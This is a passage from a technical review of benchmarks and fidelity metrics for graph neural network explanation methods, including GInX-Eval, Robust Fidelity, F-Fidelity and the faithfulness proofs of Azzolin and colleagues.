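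Some of the low scores may come from the network rather than the explanation methods. GIN's F1 was above 98% on five tasks and about 93% on PAINS and large rings. The 93% on large rings is unimpressive because only 5.5% of the molecules have one. If the F1 is an average weighted by class size, always answering "no" would score about 92%. Three versions of another network, ProtGNN, all scored 91.63%, which suggests that they always answered "no". If GIN learned little about large rings, a faithful explanation need not highlight them. Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that the networks use the intended chemistry. On PAINS, networks with a higher F1 also tended to get better location scores.

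A suggested explanation for many of the errors is that message passing spreads information to neighbouring atoms. Some methods highlighted atoms next to the pattern instead of the pattern itself, which fits this explanation, but testing it would require comparing networks that differ only in depth.

### Better than a random order?

The two-million-explanation benchmark by Nerini and colleagues uses no known answer. Its ten tasks involve classification and regression for both nodes and links. The edge scores come from a removal test. For each prediction, the benchmark deletes edges in the order given by the explanation until the prediction changes, with a limit of 100. It then deletes the same number in random order. With $C(k)$ as the output after k deletions in the explanation's order, $C_{\text{rand}}(k)$ as the output in a random order and K as the number of deletions, the score is

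$$\text{Pertinence} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[C(k) < C_{\text{rand}}(k)\big]$$

averaged over many random orders. Ties count as failures, so a score slightly below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that a ranking is worse than random.

| Edge pertinence | Node classification | Node regression | Link classification | Link regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
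| Gradient × Input | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Saliency and Gradient × Input should be equal for unweighted edges. They probably differ here because standard software takes the absolute value of the gradient for saliency. An edge that strongly opposes the prediction then ranks near the top, even though deleting it strengthens the prediction. If this is the cause, discarding the sign worsens the results far more than replacing integrated gradients with a single gradient, which worsens them by at most 0.01. Integrated gradients also took about 100 times as long.

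Nerini and colleagues attribute the weak results of GNNExplainer and GraphMask to a lack of access to the network's internals, but that can't be right for GNNExplainer, which computes gradients through the network in every round. A better explanation is that it optimises its masks to preserve a prediction, while pertinence measures how quickly deletion destroys it. The problem is also specific to edges. GNNExplainer scored 0.90 on node features in node classification, close to the 0.94 of the best gradient methods. GraphMask took over three seconds per explanation and varied between runs, which suggests that the benchmark optimised it separately for each prediction instead of using shared training. Without shared training, GraphMask had lost most of its recall on the star task.

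This benchmark used only two-layer networks and did not include plain occlusion. Its results therefore can't show whether gradient methods would still lead in deeper networks, or whether occlusion would have done even better than they did, given that the test works by deletion.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, asked only whether saliency finds better edges than chance. For every test node, they selected the 10% of edges within two hops with the highest saliency, calculated the characterization score, and subtracted the score of a random 10%. They multiplied the difference by 100, and zero means saliency did no better than chance. They tested eight models on eight datasets.

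Saliency usually beat chance, but the margin depended heavily on the model. On Cora, the margin was 11.6 for a GCN, 11.3 for a GAT and 30.2 for GraphSAGE. On the Wikipedia graph WikiCS, the margins for the same three models were 23.7, 25.8 and 51.8. On Citeseer, the GCN's margin was 5.4 with a standard deviation of 5.7, so saliency may not have beaten chance there. GFT, a model pretrained on several graphs, had the highest average margin, at 31.3. Five of the eight models averaged 14 or less.

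Random edges are a weak baseline, however. A neighbour with hundreds of links fills the two-hop neighbourhood with edges that barely affect the target, so a random 10% will contain few of the target's own edges. Picking the edges closest to the target would probably beat random selection too. Guo and colleagues did not include that baseline, which would also test for Faber and colleagues' trivial explanations.

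### Graphs unlike the training data

Removing a large part of a graph can leave something unlike anything the network saw in training, so the output may change because the graph is unfamiliar, not because it has lost important information. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) showed this in *GInX-Eval* with an explainer they call Inverse, which ranks the irrelevant edges first. Removing those edges should not matter, but it lowered the accuracy of networks on BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset, and on the MUTAG molecules. On MNISTbin, a dataset of digit images turned into graphs, Inverse had the best fidelity of all the explainers when only the top-ranked edges were kept.

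GInX-Eval tries to repair the removal test by letting the network adapt. For each fraction t from 10% upwards, it removes the top-ranked edges from all training and test graphs, fine-tunes the network on the reduced training graphs and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs:

$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{test accuracy after removing the top } t$$

If accuracy stays low after fine-tuning, the removed edges contained information about the label that the network could not extract from the rest of the graph. With fine-tuning, removing the irrelevant edges no longer lowered accuracy.

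The ranking of the methods also changed. Occlusion and Grad-CAM had been the best methods on four of six datasets by ordinary keep-only fidelity with edge weights set to zero. Under GInX, occlusion and the gradient methods scored lowest on every dataset except Benzene, while GNNExplainer did about as well as the known answer. This is one of the few graph benchmarks to include plain occlusion, which ranked alongside gradient methods on both measures.

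The new ranking is open to doubt because, on every dataset with a known answer except Benzene, removing random edges hurt the network about as much as removing the correct ones. This happens because a house has six edges, so removing a random 30% of a graph's edges breaks about 88% of houses. On such a dataset the test barely distinguishes a perfect explanation from a random one, so "no better than random" is not a serious criticism. Random removal also damages every copy of a redundant pattern, whereas removing a good explanation of one copy can leave the others intact.

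Fine-tuning also changes what the test measures. GInX-Eval assumes that if the fine-tuned network still predicts well without certain edges, the original network did not rely on them. But the original may have relied on an edge whose information was also available elsewhere in the graph, and fine-tuning teaches the network to use that other source. The missing edges can even reveal the label, because an explanation depends on the predicted class. If a method removes a different shape for each class, the network can learn to recognise the class from what is missing. Amara and colleagues present GInX-Eval as a tool for validating other measures rather than as a routine test, because it requires so much retraining.

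### Removing less at a time

Robust Fidelity, which Zheng, Shirani and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the original network and removes only a random part of the explanation:

$$\mathrm{RFid}^+ = \mathbb{E}_S\big[\,p(\hat y \mid G) - p(\hat y \mid G \setminus S)\,\big]$$

Here S includes each edge of the explanation with a fixed probability κ, such as 0.3. The keep-only version deletes edges outside the explanation in the same way. Both versions assume that the network still works on a lightly thinned graph. That is plausible for a small κ, but a small κ also makes the test less likely to remove several redundant edges together.

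*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the network on graphs that have lost a random fraction of their elements, up to a limit β, and never removes more than that limit in the test. Unlike in GInX-Eval, the removals during training don't depend on any explanation, so they can't leak its pattern. The method assumes that the fine-tuned network still works like the original, and that removals based on an explanation resemble the random ones in training. The number of removals is the same, but a network can respond quite differently to ten edges missing from one ring than to ten missing edges scattered across the graph.

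### Why the measures are not interchangeable

Like Fid⁺, Robust Fidelity also has the weakness that it does not penalise an explanation for including irrelevant edges. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) proves this for both metrics. If a prediction depends on only one edge, an explanation consisting of that edge gets the same score under either metric as one that adds nine irrelevant edges. This is because Fid⁺ removes the important edge in both cases, and Robust Fidelity removes it with probability κ in both.

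A fidelity test can distinguish small explanations from large ones by removing a fixed number of edges from each. If it removes one edge at random, it always hits the important edge in a one-edge explanation but only one time in ten in a ten-edge explanation. On a synthetic dataset, when explanations grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, Robust Fidelity rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while the score with a fixed number of removals fell from 54 to 34.

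Azzolin and colleagues also prove that an explanation can score as well as possible on one measure and as badly as possible on another, even when the measures differ only in which changes to the graph they allow. They tested three networks that produce their own explanations and scored sufficiency in two ways. When the changes included swapping in the irrelevant part of another graph, a network called LECI scored 81 and one called GSAT scored 78. When the only changes were random deletions, LECI scored 82 and GSAT scored 84. The gaps between the two networks are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the reversal alone is weak evidence. But GSAT's six-point rise is clearly larger than its variation of one or two points.

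Demanding perfect faithfulness does not avoid these choices for injective networks, which give different outputs for any two different neighbourhoods. An explanation is perfectly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. Azzolin and colleagues show that when an injective network with L layers makes a node prediction, the only perfectly faithful explanation is the entire neighbourhood within L hops. For a graph prediction, it is the whole graph. Neither explanation depends on what the network has learned, and the explanation of a node grows with every added layer. A useful explanation has to ignore small effects, and fidelity measures differ in which effects they ignore.
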